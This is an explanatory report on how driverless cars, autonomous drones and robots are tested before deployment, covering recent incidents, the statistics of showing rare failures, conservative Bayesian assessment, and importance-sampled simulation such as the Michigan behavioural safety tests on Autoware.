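# Testing autonomous machines that can harm bystanders before they are deployed

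## What a test before deployment has to show

Autonomous machines sense their surroundings and choose their own physical actions, with no person steering them from moment to moment. Well-known examples include driverless cars, armed drones, automatic air-defence guns and mobile warehouse robots. Many of them work close to bystanders, who are neither the machine's users nor its intended targets, and who bear part of the risk without having agreed to it.

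Manufacturers, armed forces and regulators test autonomous machines before deployment to find out how they will behave around people. The tests are good evidence that a machine works, but much weaker evidence of how often it will injure somebody or attack the wrong person in daily use. This weakness has several causes, and specialists disagree about the remedy. Some want better tests, while others want limits on the machines or, for certain weapons, a ban.

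### Three machines and two kinds of harm

At about 8:30 on the morning of January 23, 2026, an empty driverless car operated by the robotaxi company Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the collision in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl got out of the last car in a queue and crossed quickly through the gap between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries.

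The drone case comes from the war in Ukraine, where Russian forces sent a drone to strike a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Drawing on New York Times reporting, Staples (2026) writes in *The AI drone that killed on its own* that software on board picked the propane tanks as the target and that no remote pilot took part in the choice. The drone missed the tanks, hit a wall and exploded, killing three people sheltering nearby. Ukrainian forensic teams found no antenna in the wreckage, so no operator could have called off the attack after launch.

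The robot case is imaginary. It adapts an example from the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, which the Department of Defense published in September 2025 for the people who test its machines. In the example, a robot arm has to pick up a tool without touching anything else in its workspace. The guidebook uses the arm to show how hard that rule is to write down. "Do not contact objects" contradicts "grasp the tool", and no list of forbidden objects can include everything that might turn up. If the arm is mounted on a heavy wheeled base in a warehouse or a kitchen, the things it must not touch include a worker's hand and a crawling child.

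The car and the robot can injure a person they fail to avoid. A weapon can do that too, but it can also use force on a person its software classified as a target. Although an explosive caused the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, they resemble the car crash in this respect, because the software was aiming at tanks and the weapon missed and killed bystanders.

A weapon can attack someone by mistake only if it looks for people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants in a field. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets, and that after launch "we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. If that description is accurate, a farmer who wandered into the field would be in danger even if the weapon worked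 as its makers intended.

Both drones count as autonomous weapons because, once activated, they select and attack targets without further human action. The two harms need different tests. To test for failures of avoidance, a tester puts something in the machine's way and sees whether the machine hits it. To test for mistaken attacks, the tester must show the weapon people it should not attack and count how often it attacks them. A high accuracy score is not reassuring here, because better aim makes a mistaken attack more deadly.

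### What the operator used to do

Engineers commonly describe an autonomous machine as running a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. They borrowed the loop from the American colonel John Boyd's account of how people make decisions. Sensors turn light or radio signals into data. Software interprets the data by comparing them with a stored model of the world, producing a result such as "a pedestrian is entering the lane". It then selects one of the available actions, which brakes, rotors or a gripper carry out. The loop repeats for as long as the machine runs.

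Each step depends on the one before. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that a delay or a badly calibrated sensor in one step can grow into a serious problem in a later step, and that a complete machine may fail even though every component passed its own test. It is also hard to tell from the machine's outward behavior which step caused a failure. If a car does not slow for a pedestrian, its sensors may have missed her, its software may have labelled her as something else, or the software may have identified her correctly but chosen the wrong response.

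Correct behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. The guidebook describes a hypothetical vision component that its designers wanted to recognise stop signs, but that learned to react to a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. A car with that component would stop at every stop sign on a test course.

With older machines, a person interpreted the situation and decided what to do, and armies and road authorities dealt with that person separately from the machine. Tate and Sparrow (2018) give the example of a rifle in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, a paper on how the US military buys autonomous machines. The rifle's safety certificate covers whether it will explode in the user's face, burn the user, or fire in a direction other than where it points. It doesn't cover the risk that a soldier will shoot a civilian, because armies handle that by screening and training soldiers.

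An autonomous weapon has no soldier to screen and train, so its design must prevent the harms that screening and training used to prevent, and somebody has to check that it does. The guidebook describes this as a shift of responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. It also notes that much responsibility has to shift, because human operators spend years learning to avoid and reduce the dangers of the systems they use.

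A remote supervisor only partly replaces a person on the scene. The guidebook mentions an operator who watches over a fleet of warehouse robots and can shut them down if something looks wrong. After a Waymo car's collision in Santa Monica, an agent in Novi, Michigan, contacted the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Such supervision is useful for a stalled robot or a blocked street, but does little at the moment a child runs out.

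### Can it do the task, how often will it fail, and what is the worst it can do?

A test may have to show that a machine can do a task, that it does the task reliably, or that it will never do a particular harmful thing. Much confusion comes from treating evidence for one of these as evidence for all three. Tate and Sparrow explain the difference with the example of a marksman. A marksman can show the ability to hit a six-inch target at 400 metres by hitting it. Showing that the marksman hits it reliably takes more shots and some statistics. Showing that an infantryman will never shoot a civilian is so difficult that armies do not try, yet the public may well demand convincing evidence that an autonomous weapon never will.

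The failure rate is the number of harmful failures per mile, hour or encounter in the conditions of real use. A demonstration provides little evidence about this rate. Suppose a warehouse robot meets people 100,000 times in a year. In 99,900 of those encounters the person is walking upright, and the robot fails to stop once. In the other 100 the person is crouching behind a pallet, and the robot fails to stop ten times. The failure rate is 11 in 100,000, and ten of the eleven failures involve crouching people, who make up only a thousandth of the encounters. In a demonstration with people walking upright, the robot would almost certainly stop every time.

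The failure rate is the sum, over every kind of encounter, of how common that kind is multiplied by how often the machine fails in it. A demonstration gives a rough value for one term of that sum. For some products, engineers can estimate the other terms without testing every case. Tate and Sparrow mention car tyres, which nobody tests on every mix of surface, temperature and wetness. Engineers know from physics which factors matter, and a tyre's grip changes smoothly enough for them to infer how it will behave between the tested points.

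Neither condition generally holds for autonomy software. Testers do not know in advance which inputs will matter, and a small change in one of them may change behaviour abruptly. The gaps between tested cases are also very large, since the guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, traffic, bystanders, opponents and friendly forces can combine in billions to trillions of ways.

The worst outcome has to be assessed separately from the average one. Tate and Sparrow note that nobody can prove a negative, and that buyers settle in practice for reasonable confidence. Ordinary defence risk management deals with identified dangers that have perhaps a 5 percent chance of occurring. For an autonomous machine, the evidence has to show that catastrophes nobody has thought of are extremely unlikely, with several zeros after the decimal point in their probability. Part of the evidence is physical, since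 a robot's weight and top speed limit how hard it can hit, whatever its software selects. A drone that carries explosive can kill people when it misses its target, as the one in Zaporizhzhia did.

The argument over the Santa Monica crash shows that the questions are separate. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo's own model, which the company describes as peer-reviewed, predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Taken at face value, the comparison is good evidence of capability, since the car braked well once the child was already running into the road.

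The US road regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation to establish whether the car exercised appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles around (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Waymo's comparison cannot settle this, because it takes the emergency as given. A careful driver might have approached the parked vehicles more slowly and never faced the emergency. A test that begins when the child appears leaves out the driving beforehand, which affects how many emergencies the car meets and therefore its failure rate.

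People can disagree even about whether to count an event as a failure. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley Crosswalk* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a San Francisco father who pushed a stroller between a Waymo and his two-year-old daughter after she fell. The car stopped about 13 feet away. He believes he narrowly saved her, but Waymo says the car had already stopped before he stepped in. Whether the episode was a near-failure depends on what the car would have done without him.

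### Where the tests take place

In a simulation, the machine's software runs in a computer model of all or part of the world. Testers can repeat a dangerous event thousands of times without hurting anyone, but the results are only as accurate as the model. A test track is closed ground where the real machine encounters props, dummies and trained staff. A live trial puts the machine in real traffic or among the public, often with a safety operator who can take over. It gives the most realistic evidence, but it puts bystanders at risk.

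Tracks and simulations are well suited to scenario tests, in which the tester stages a situation and the machine passes or fails. For example, a child-sized dummy slides out from behind a parked SUV, and the car passes if it stops in time. A pass shows that the machine can cope with that situation, but not how often the situation arises or what the machine would do in one that the tester did not think to stage.

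Every test result is also tied to the conditions in which designers intend the machine to operate, including places, weather, speeds and kinds of encounter. Engineers call these conditions the "operational design domain". The NTSB notes that Waymo describes its system as "Level 4", an industry grade for cars that do all the driving themselves, but only within restricted areas or conditions. Conditions can change over a short distance. The Santa Monica crash happened where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone.

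### Four difficulties and four views

Four things make the second and third questions hard to answer before deployment:

- **Rarity.** Serious failures are so infrequent that a fleet must run for a very long time before their number reveals much.
- **Unrealistic stand-ins.** Dummies and simulated pedestrians differ from real people, and testers may not know which differences affect the machine.
- **Opponents.** An adaptive adversary, who watches the machine and changes tactics to defeat it, will seek out the situations that testers left out.
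- **Change.** A software update or a new location can make an old result obsolete, as when an army sends a vehicle built for American roads to Britain, where traffic keeps to the left.

People who accept all of this still draw different conclusions. Some think simulation and test ranges can supply enough evidence if testers use them well. Others treat tests as one part of a safety case, which is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They would also physically limit what the machine can do. Advocates of staged use think the matter can be settled only by using the machines in the field, and would start with a few closely watched machines and add more as the record grows.

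The remaining view, which applies only to weapons, is that states should restrict or ban any weapon that nobody can test adequately. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argued for new rules partly because people cannot inspect the inner workings of many AI-enabled weapons. Governments were due in Geneva days later, in November 2026, to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

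## How much testing it takes to show that harm is rare

People who disagree about how to test autonomous machines mostly accept the same arithmetic for rare failures. It gives the number of miles, hours or encounters a machine must complete before its record is good evidence that failures are rarer than a chosen limit. The tester needs only a count of the machine's failures and a measure of how much it was used, and doesn't have to know how it works.

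### A record with no failures

Suppose a machine causes harm at a rate of R per mile, so its chance of getting through any one mile safely is 1 − R. If every mile is an independent trial, the chance of n safe miles in a row is (1 − R)ⁿ. When R is small, this is almost exactly e^(−Rn), where e is about 2.718.

A dangerous machine can have a long clean record, but only by luck. The tester therefore picks a confidence level C, commonly 95 percent, and makes the test so long that a machine with a failure rate of R or worse would get through it cleanly no more than 5 percent of the time. That means setting e^(−Rn) equal to 1 − C. Solving for n gives

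n = −ln(1 − C) / R

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 95 percent confidence the top of the fraction is 2.996, so a convenient shortcut is to divide three by the rate. Showing that a machine fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. For 99 percent confidence the three becomes 4.6.

A machine at or above the limit would fail the test at least 95 times out of 100. The 95 percent describes the test, so a clean run does not show that this particular machine has a 95 percent chance of being safe.

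### Deaths per mile

The best-known use of the formula is in *Driving to safety*, a study from the American research institute RAND. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need twelve and a half years to cover it.

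This is the smallest of their answers because it assumes no deaths. Once deaths occur, the tester has to estimate the rate from the number of deaths, and the estimate's precision improves only with the square root of that number. Getting within 20 percent of the true rate, at 95 percent confidence, takes (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. If the cars are as dangerous as human drivers, the test would kill those 96 people over 8.8 billion miles and 400 years of driving.

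Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even longer. Suppose they really cause 20 percent fewer deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that about 5 billion miles would be enough to show this at 95 percent confidence, but a test of that length would miss the improvement half the time. The cars would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, which would take the same fleet 518 years. If the improvement were only 5 percent, the distance would be 215 billion miles.

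More frequent kinds of harm need much less driving. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's distances in miles, all at 95 percent confidence.

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, from a record with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
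| Rate 20 percent below the human one, with an 80 percent chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Companies have already driven some of the shorter distances. According to TechSpot, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million Waymo miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That mileage is far too short to compare death rates. Even 50 million miles without a death would show only that the rate is below about 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate.

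The human benchmark, the rate at which people doing the same task in the same conditions cause the same harm, is itself uncertain. The rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers all American roads and all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, and it was 1.73 in 1994. Kalra and Paddock treat the rate as fixed and exactly known, which makes their test distances too short. The rate also includes deaths of drivers and passengers. Deaths of bystanders alone are rarer, so it would take more miles to show that driverless cars cause no more of them than people do.

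One objection is that the 400 years come from an arbitrary choice of 100 cars. In a mailing-list exchange in December 2025, the software engineer Derek Jones pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass use before it begins, and a fleet of 100,000 cars is already mass use. He compared the problem with certifying airliners. Regulators know from past records that most types turned out to be safe, but they have to judge whether a new type will be an exception.

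### Mistaken attacks per encounter

For an armed machine, the natural unit of testing is the encounter. Suppose an army wants to show that a weapon attacks fewer than one in 10,000 of the people it should leave alone. Testers present it with civilians, or stand-ins for them, and count the attacks. By the formula, the weapon has to complete about 30,000 of these encounters without attacking anyone, which takes 300 days at 100 encounters a day.

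A failure need not end the test, but it does make the test longer. In the original RAND report, Kalra and Paddock generalize the formula to any number of failures. The general version adds the chances that a machine right at the limit has no failures, one failure and so on, up to the number observed. For one failure, n must satisfy (1 + Rn)e^(−Rn) = 0.05. The solution is Rn = 4.74, or about 47,000 encounters. Two failures raise the total to about 63,000.

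Testers have to decide in advance how many mistakes to allow. If they plan for 30,000 encounters without a mistake and extend the test to 47,000 only when one occurs, a weapon whose error rate is exactly at the limit will pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

Many acceptable weapons would fail the 30,000-encounter test. One that attacks the wrong person once in 20,000 encounters is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing the test without a mistake. Even a weapon ten times as good as required would fail about a quarter of the time. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by agreeing to a longer test that allows a few mistakes.

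A rate of one in 10,000 may also still mean frequent mistakes. If an army fields 1,000 such weapons and each encounters 100 civilians a day, they will make ten mistaken attacks a day. Cutting that to one every ten days requires a rate of one in a million, and showing that rate takes about 3 million encounters without a mistaken attack.

### Earlier results on aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began controlling aircraft. American guidance for civil airliners called for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. In 1993 two papers concluded, with different arguments, that no feasible amount of testing could show that software was that reliable.

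In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before failing. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years to see a single failure.

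Testing can take impractically long even if developers fix each fault as it appears. Butler and Finelli used experimental data on six programs to estimate how long it would take to find the last fault that had to be removed, assuming that the failure rate kept falling along the same trend. Their estimates ranged from about 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that testing improves reliability more slowly as it continues, because faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it helps less. They give data from a military-style command and control system in which total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some large commercial systems, about a third of the faults each caused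 an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli also examined backup systems. Suppose three teams each write a program for the same job, and a voting device acts on the majority answer. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two programs will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. Testers can calculate this rate without a trillion test runs, but it is wrong if the programs tend to fail together. To rule that out, they would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

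In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million test inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this is because some inputs are hard for every programmer. By the same reasoning, two separately designed pedestrian detectors may both miss a person in dark clothing at night.

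According to Littlewood and Strigini, if an assessor starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then watches it run for some period without failing, the chance that it will run for the same period again without failing is one half. A car that has gone 100 million miles without killing anyone would have an even chance of reaching 200 million without a death. An assessor would have to watch a system run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of running for another billion.

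### What the formula takes for granted

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, the machine does not change during testing, and the test conditions match the conditions of use.

Staged tests can easily break the assumption of independence. Suppose the 30,000 encounters consist of 300 scenes, each repeated 100 times. If the weapon reacts to each scene the same way every time, the repetitions add no information, and the tester has only 300 independent trials. A test with no mistakes would then show only that the weapon makes fewer than about one mistake in 100. Road testing has a milder form of the problem, since a million miles driven in one dry city over one summer include the same junctions and weather many times.

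Developers also keep changing the software. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, but runs ten software versions in turn, each for the same distance. The current version has driven 27.5 million miles, enough to show only that it causes fewer than about 11 deaths per 100 million miles. The miles driven by earlier versions count only if those versions behave like the current one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted repair can add a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the system.

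Testing under conditions that don't match real use can make a dangerous machine appear safe. The warehouse robot described earlier failed in 11 of 100,000 encounters, and ten of those failures involved the few people who were crouching. If testers ran 30,000 encounters using only upright people, there would be about a 74 percent chance of seeing no failures. With that result, they would conclude at 95 percent confidence that the robot fails less than once in 10,000 encounters. Its true rate is slightly higher, at 1.1 in 10,000, and would be about ten in 10,000 in a warehouse where people crouch ten times as often.

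*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that testers cannot calculate a failure rate from even a very long list of scenario tests unless they also know how often each scenario occurs. If they know this, they can use importance sampling, which means making rare dangerous events frequent in a test and then weighting the results to reflect how often those events really occur.

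Strigini accepts that the assumptions are normally false but still finds the calculation useful as a best case. If a company's evidence would not support its claim even with a machine that never changed and a test that matched real use perfectly, the claim is certainly too strong.

### Adding what is known about the design

The zero-failure formula uses only the test record, so its result is the same whether or not an engineer has checked the car's emergency braking code line by line. Strigini considers this unrealistic, because nobody would develop a driverless car without taking many precautions, and those precautions justify some confidence before the first test mile.

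Bayesian statistics provides a way to count that confidence. The assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, then raises or lowers it according to how well that rate predicts the test results. But few people can honestly assign a probability to every possible rate, and when a test produces few or no failures, arbitrary initial choices can decide the answer.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2020), Zhao, Robu, Strigini and colleagues describe a method that requires much less from the assessor, which they call conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor supplies only one statement, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the car meets its design target", and a floor below which no real car's failure rate could fall. Many sets of starting probabilities fit such a statement, and the method uses whichever leads to the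 lowest confidence at the end.

The main example uses the death rate for human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles. The developers aimed for a car 100 times safer than that, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that they succeeded. The claim to be shown is only that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

The method then assumes the worst about the remaining 10 percent. The worst case is a car only slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because it could drive a long way without a death and look just like a good one. A far more dangerous car would probably kill someone early in the test.

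The assessor therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the good car. To reach 95 percent confidence, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1, so the test drive has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. The good car will almost certainly complete a test of n miles without a death. The chance that the bad one will do so is e^(−Rn), where R is the human rate. A drive of that length without a death multiplies the odds by about e^(Rn), which reaches 2.1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million in the RAND calculation.

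The saving comes entirely from the confidence held before testing. In the table below, the distances for 10 and 90 percent come from Zhao and colleagues, and the other two are calculated from their formula.

| Confidence, before testing, that the car meets its target | Death-free miles needed for 95 percent confidence that it is as safe as human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 476 million |
| 50 percent | 273 million |
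| 90 percent | 69 million |
| 95 percent | none |

An assessor who starts out 10 percent confident that the car is safe enough has to ask for more driving than Kalra and Paddock did, while one who starts out 95 percent confident can approve it without any. Two honest experts could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same car from the same record.

A single death during the test erases this advantage. The zero-failure figure of 275 million miles rises to about 435 million, but the conservative method's requirement, with 90 percent starting confidence, rises from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because the method also makes the worst assumption about the good car, which after a death is that it would almost never kill anyone. Under that assumption, one death is very strong evidence that the car being tested is not the good car.

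The method can make testing practical for less demanding targets. Zhao and colleagues describe vehicles that inspect offshore rigs, where a suitable limit might be one failure per 1,000 miles. If the designers aimed for one failure per 10,000 miles and the assessor is 90 percent confident that they achieved it, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough, compared with about 3,000 by the zero-failure formula. In a later journal version of the work, *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues still expect some reliability targets to remain too high to verify in practice.

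Much therefore depends on whether an assessor can justify a starting confidence like 90 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulations, or on simple backup systems that use no machine learning and that engineers can check by conventional methods. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to justify enough starting confidence for the safety people want from driverless cars.

A maker's past success can also justify confidence in its next machine, but much confidence requires a long record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that it will succeed in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90 percent, the maker would need eight earlier cars that were all 100 times safer than human drivers, and someone would first have to have shown that each of them was that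 safe.

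## The view that enough can be tested in simulation and on test ranges

Kalra and Paddock calculated their distances by assuming that test cars meet danger only as often as cars do in ordinary driving. In a simulation, testers can use importance sampling to make a pedestrian step out in every second run, then correct the results for how rarely this happens on real roads. Some researchers argue that this removes most of the extra testing that rare events require, so an independent laboratory could measure a driverless car's crash rate before the car goes on sale or carries a passenger.

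Henry Liu at the University of Michigan, Shuo Feng at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and their colleagues have developed this argument the furthest, for cars. The US Department of Defense's test offices apply related methods to military machines, but put less effort into estimating rates and more into finding the conditions in which a machine begins to fail.

### How importance sampling works

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in one of every million encounters with a car, and the car hits one in ten of those pedestrians. The true rate is then one collision in 10 million encounters. A tester who does not know that rate could estimate it by simulating encounters as they occur in real life and counting the collisions. The typical relative error of the estimate is about one divided by the square root of the number of collisions, so reducing it to 10 percent takes about 100 collisions,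 or a billion simulated encounters.

Now the tester makes the pedestrian step out in half the runs. The car hits someone in one run out of 20, which greatly exaggerates the danger, so the tester gives each run a weight:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Here x is what happens in the run, p(x) is its probability in real traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the test. For a run with a step-out, the weight is one millionth divided by one half, or 0.000002. The estimated collision rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that ended in a collision, divided by the total number of runs.

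In 1,900 runs the pedestrian would step out about 950 times, and the car would hit the pedestrian about 95 times. The estimate is 95 × 0.000002 / 1,900, or one in 10 million, which matches the true rate.

The figure of 1,900 comes from the variance. Each run adds 0.000002 to the total with a probability of one in 20, and otherwise adds nothing. The variance of that amount is 19 times the square of its average, and averaging over n runs divides the variance by n. An error of 10 percent corresponds to a variance of 0.01 times the square of the average, so n is 19/0.01, or 1,900. The tester still needs roughly 100 collisions, but gets them with about 1/500,000 as many runs as the plain simulation needs.

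The saving depends on a good guess about which events are dangerous. Suppose the car also has a fault that makes it swerve into a stationary pedestrian once in 10 million encounters, which doubles its true collision rate. Only the 950 or so runs without a step-out could reveal the fault, and they have about a one in 10,000 chance of doing so. The tester would almost always report the old rate, with an apparent error of 10 percent.

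More runs would eventually expose that fault, but not one that depends on behaviour missing from the traffic model. Suppose real pedestrians also trip and fall into the road once in 2 million encounters, and the car hits half of them because its software does not treat a person lying down as a pedestrian. The true rate is then 3.5 collisions in 10 million encounters. If simulated pedestrians never fall, the estimate will settle at one in 10 million. Staging a fall would reveal the fault but would not correct the estimate, because an event with zero probability in the model also has zero weight. The tester has to think of falls, find out how often they happen and add them to the model.

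### From one pedestrian to a street full of traffic

A simulated drive contains thousands of decisions by the surrounding drivers. The drive's weight is the product of the weights of the decisions whose probability the tester changed. Suppose a driver cuts in dangerously at one opportunity in 10,000 in real traffic and one in ten in the test. The driver behind then fails to brake one time in 1,000 in real traffic and half the time in the test. Dividing each real probability by its test probability gives weights of 0.001 and 0.002, so a crash that needs both mistakes counts as two millionths of a crash.

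The hard part is choosing which decisions to change. Dangerous events are rare, and a great many variables describe the situations in which they might occur. Liu and Feng (2024) name this problem in the title of their paper, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. The problem also affects programs that try to predict danger. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, mention training data in which safe examples outnumber failures by more than a million to one, which leaves a neural network very little to learn from.

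Feng, Liu and colleagues described a way around this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error guided by rewards, to train simulated drivers to create dangerous situations. They made the training "dense" by cutting out the uneventful moments and joining up the critical ones. In *TeraSim*, a paper on the Michigan team's traffic simulator, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) put the resulting speed-up at between 1,000 and 100,000 times.

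Human drivers in Michigan have about three crashes per million miles, so measuring a rate that low to within 10 percent takes about 33 million miles of ordinary simulation. A thousandfold speed-up would reduce this to 33,000 miles, few enough that testers could repeat the measurement for each new version of the software.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the current method. At each moment, for every manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make, the simulator multiplies that manoeuvre's probability in real traffic by the probability that it would cause a crash with the car under test. It then makes the most threatening vehicle more likely to do something dangerous, while the others drive normally.

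The simulator estimates the probability of a crash using a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. The real car may have quite different weaknesses from the model. Yang and colleagues call this difference the surrogate-to-real gap, and warn that a library of dangerous situations built around one machine often works badly for another. They correct the predictions with real results as testing goes on.

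Researchers also draw a fixed share of the runs from ordinary traffic, so that every failure possible in the traffic model has some chance of appearing. This safeguard can be slow, because if one run in ten comes from ordinary traffic, a failure that the stand-in model never predicted will appear only a tenth as often as in plain simulation.

### A driving test and a traffic test

Liu and colleagues want an independent body to test driverless cars without access to the cars' software. They argue that a car can do well under existing ratings and standards and still make bad decisions in traffic. Crash-test ratings cover how well a car protects people and whether features such as emergency braking work, while the main engineering standards deal with faults and shortcomings in the car's own systems. They propose two tests of a car's decisions in traffic.

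The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a human driving test. Each competency, such as responding to a pedestrian who crosses the road, is tested in staged cases of graded difficulty. When another car cuts in, for example, the difficulty depends on the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds, which together determine how hard the tested car has to brake.

In the first trial of the scheme, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took these values from 11,701 recorded cut-ins. It rated a case as high-risk if it required harder braking than 99 percent of the human drivers had used, and left out trivial or physically impossible cases. The car attempts each case three times and fails the competency if it collides even once.

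No set of cases can include every gap and speed. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that a car that passes one case would also pass similar ones, and they define "similar" more narrowly for harder cases. In their cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure among the similar cases to zero. This makes the certificate's stated confidence too high for software whose behaviour can change abruptly when its inputs change slightly.

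The Driving Intelligence Test, the statistical part, places the car in simulated traffic for whole trips and uses importance sampling to estimate how often it crashes. On a simulated trip past the school in Santa Monica, a car that slowed down beside the parked vehicles would get credit for avoiding the emergency. It could not get that credit in a staged test that began with the child running out.

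For this test, the simulated drivers have to make realistic mistakes. At every step, each driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which can lead to a dangerous cut-in or a missed red light. The researchers adjust the frequency of different errors until the simulated crashes resemble real ones. The adjusted model produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This close agreement mainly confirms that the adjustment worked, and is weaker evidence that the simulated drivers would react realistically to a car that does not drive like a person.

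### The Autoware trial

Liu and colleagues tried both tests on Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system that they acknowledge may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. The tests took place in a digital copy of Mcity, the university's test track, which has three roundabouts and six junctions with traffic lights. The conditions were daylight, dry weather and a 30 mph speed limit. The researchers bypassed the perception software and gave the system the true position of every vehicle and person. The tests therefore covered only the system's decisions, which it made with better information than any real car has.

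The software passed six of the 14 competencies. An earlier report on the work, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), also reported six passes, but not the same six.

| Competency | Runs ending in a collision, 2026 | Result, 2026 | Result, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 0% | Pass | Fail |
| Following a car | 0% | Pass | Pass |
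| A car in the next lane drifts over | 0% | Pass | Fail |
| An oncoming car drifts over | 71% | Fail | Fail |
| An oncoming car turns left across the path | 56% | Fail | Fail |
| Turning left across traffic | 3% | Fail | Pass |
| Another car turns right into the path | 3% | Fail | Fail |
| Turning right | 32% | Fail | Fail |
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 79% | Fail | Fail |
| A pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 0% | Pass | Pass |
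| Joining a roundabout | 7% | Fail | Pass |
| Another car joins the roundabout | 46% | Fail | Fail |
| A stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane | 0% | Pass | Pass |
| Traffic lights | 0% | Pass | Pass |

Four verdicts changed between the reports. Some of the changes may reflect different cases, since the number of cut-in cases fell from 46 to 36 and left-turn cases rose from 53 to 91. But the result for joining a roundabout also changed, even though the number of cases stayed at 40. A change in the cases or the set-up can easily reverse a verdict that depends on a single collision, so the percentages are more informative than the total of six.

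In the worst result, the software hit 79 percent of pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, though it hit none at crosswalks. Liu and colleagues describe one such collision from the 2025 tests, in which the pedestrian started 14.7 metres from the car. The researchers considered that distance manageable, but the car braked late and too gently. The software had received the pedestrian's exact position, so poor sensors cannot explain the collision.

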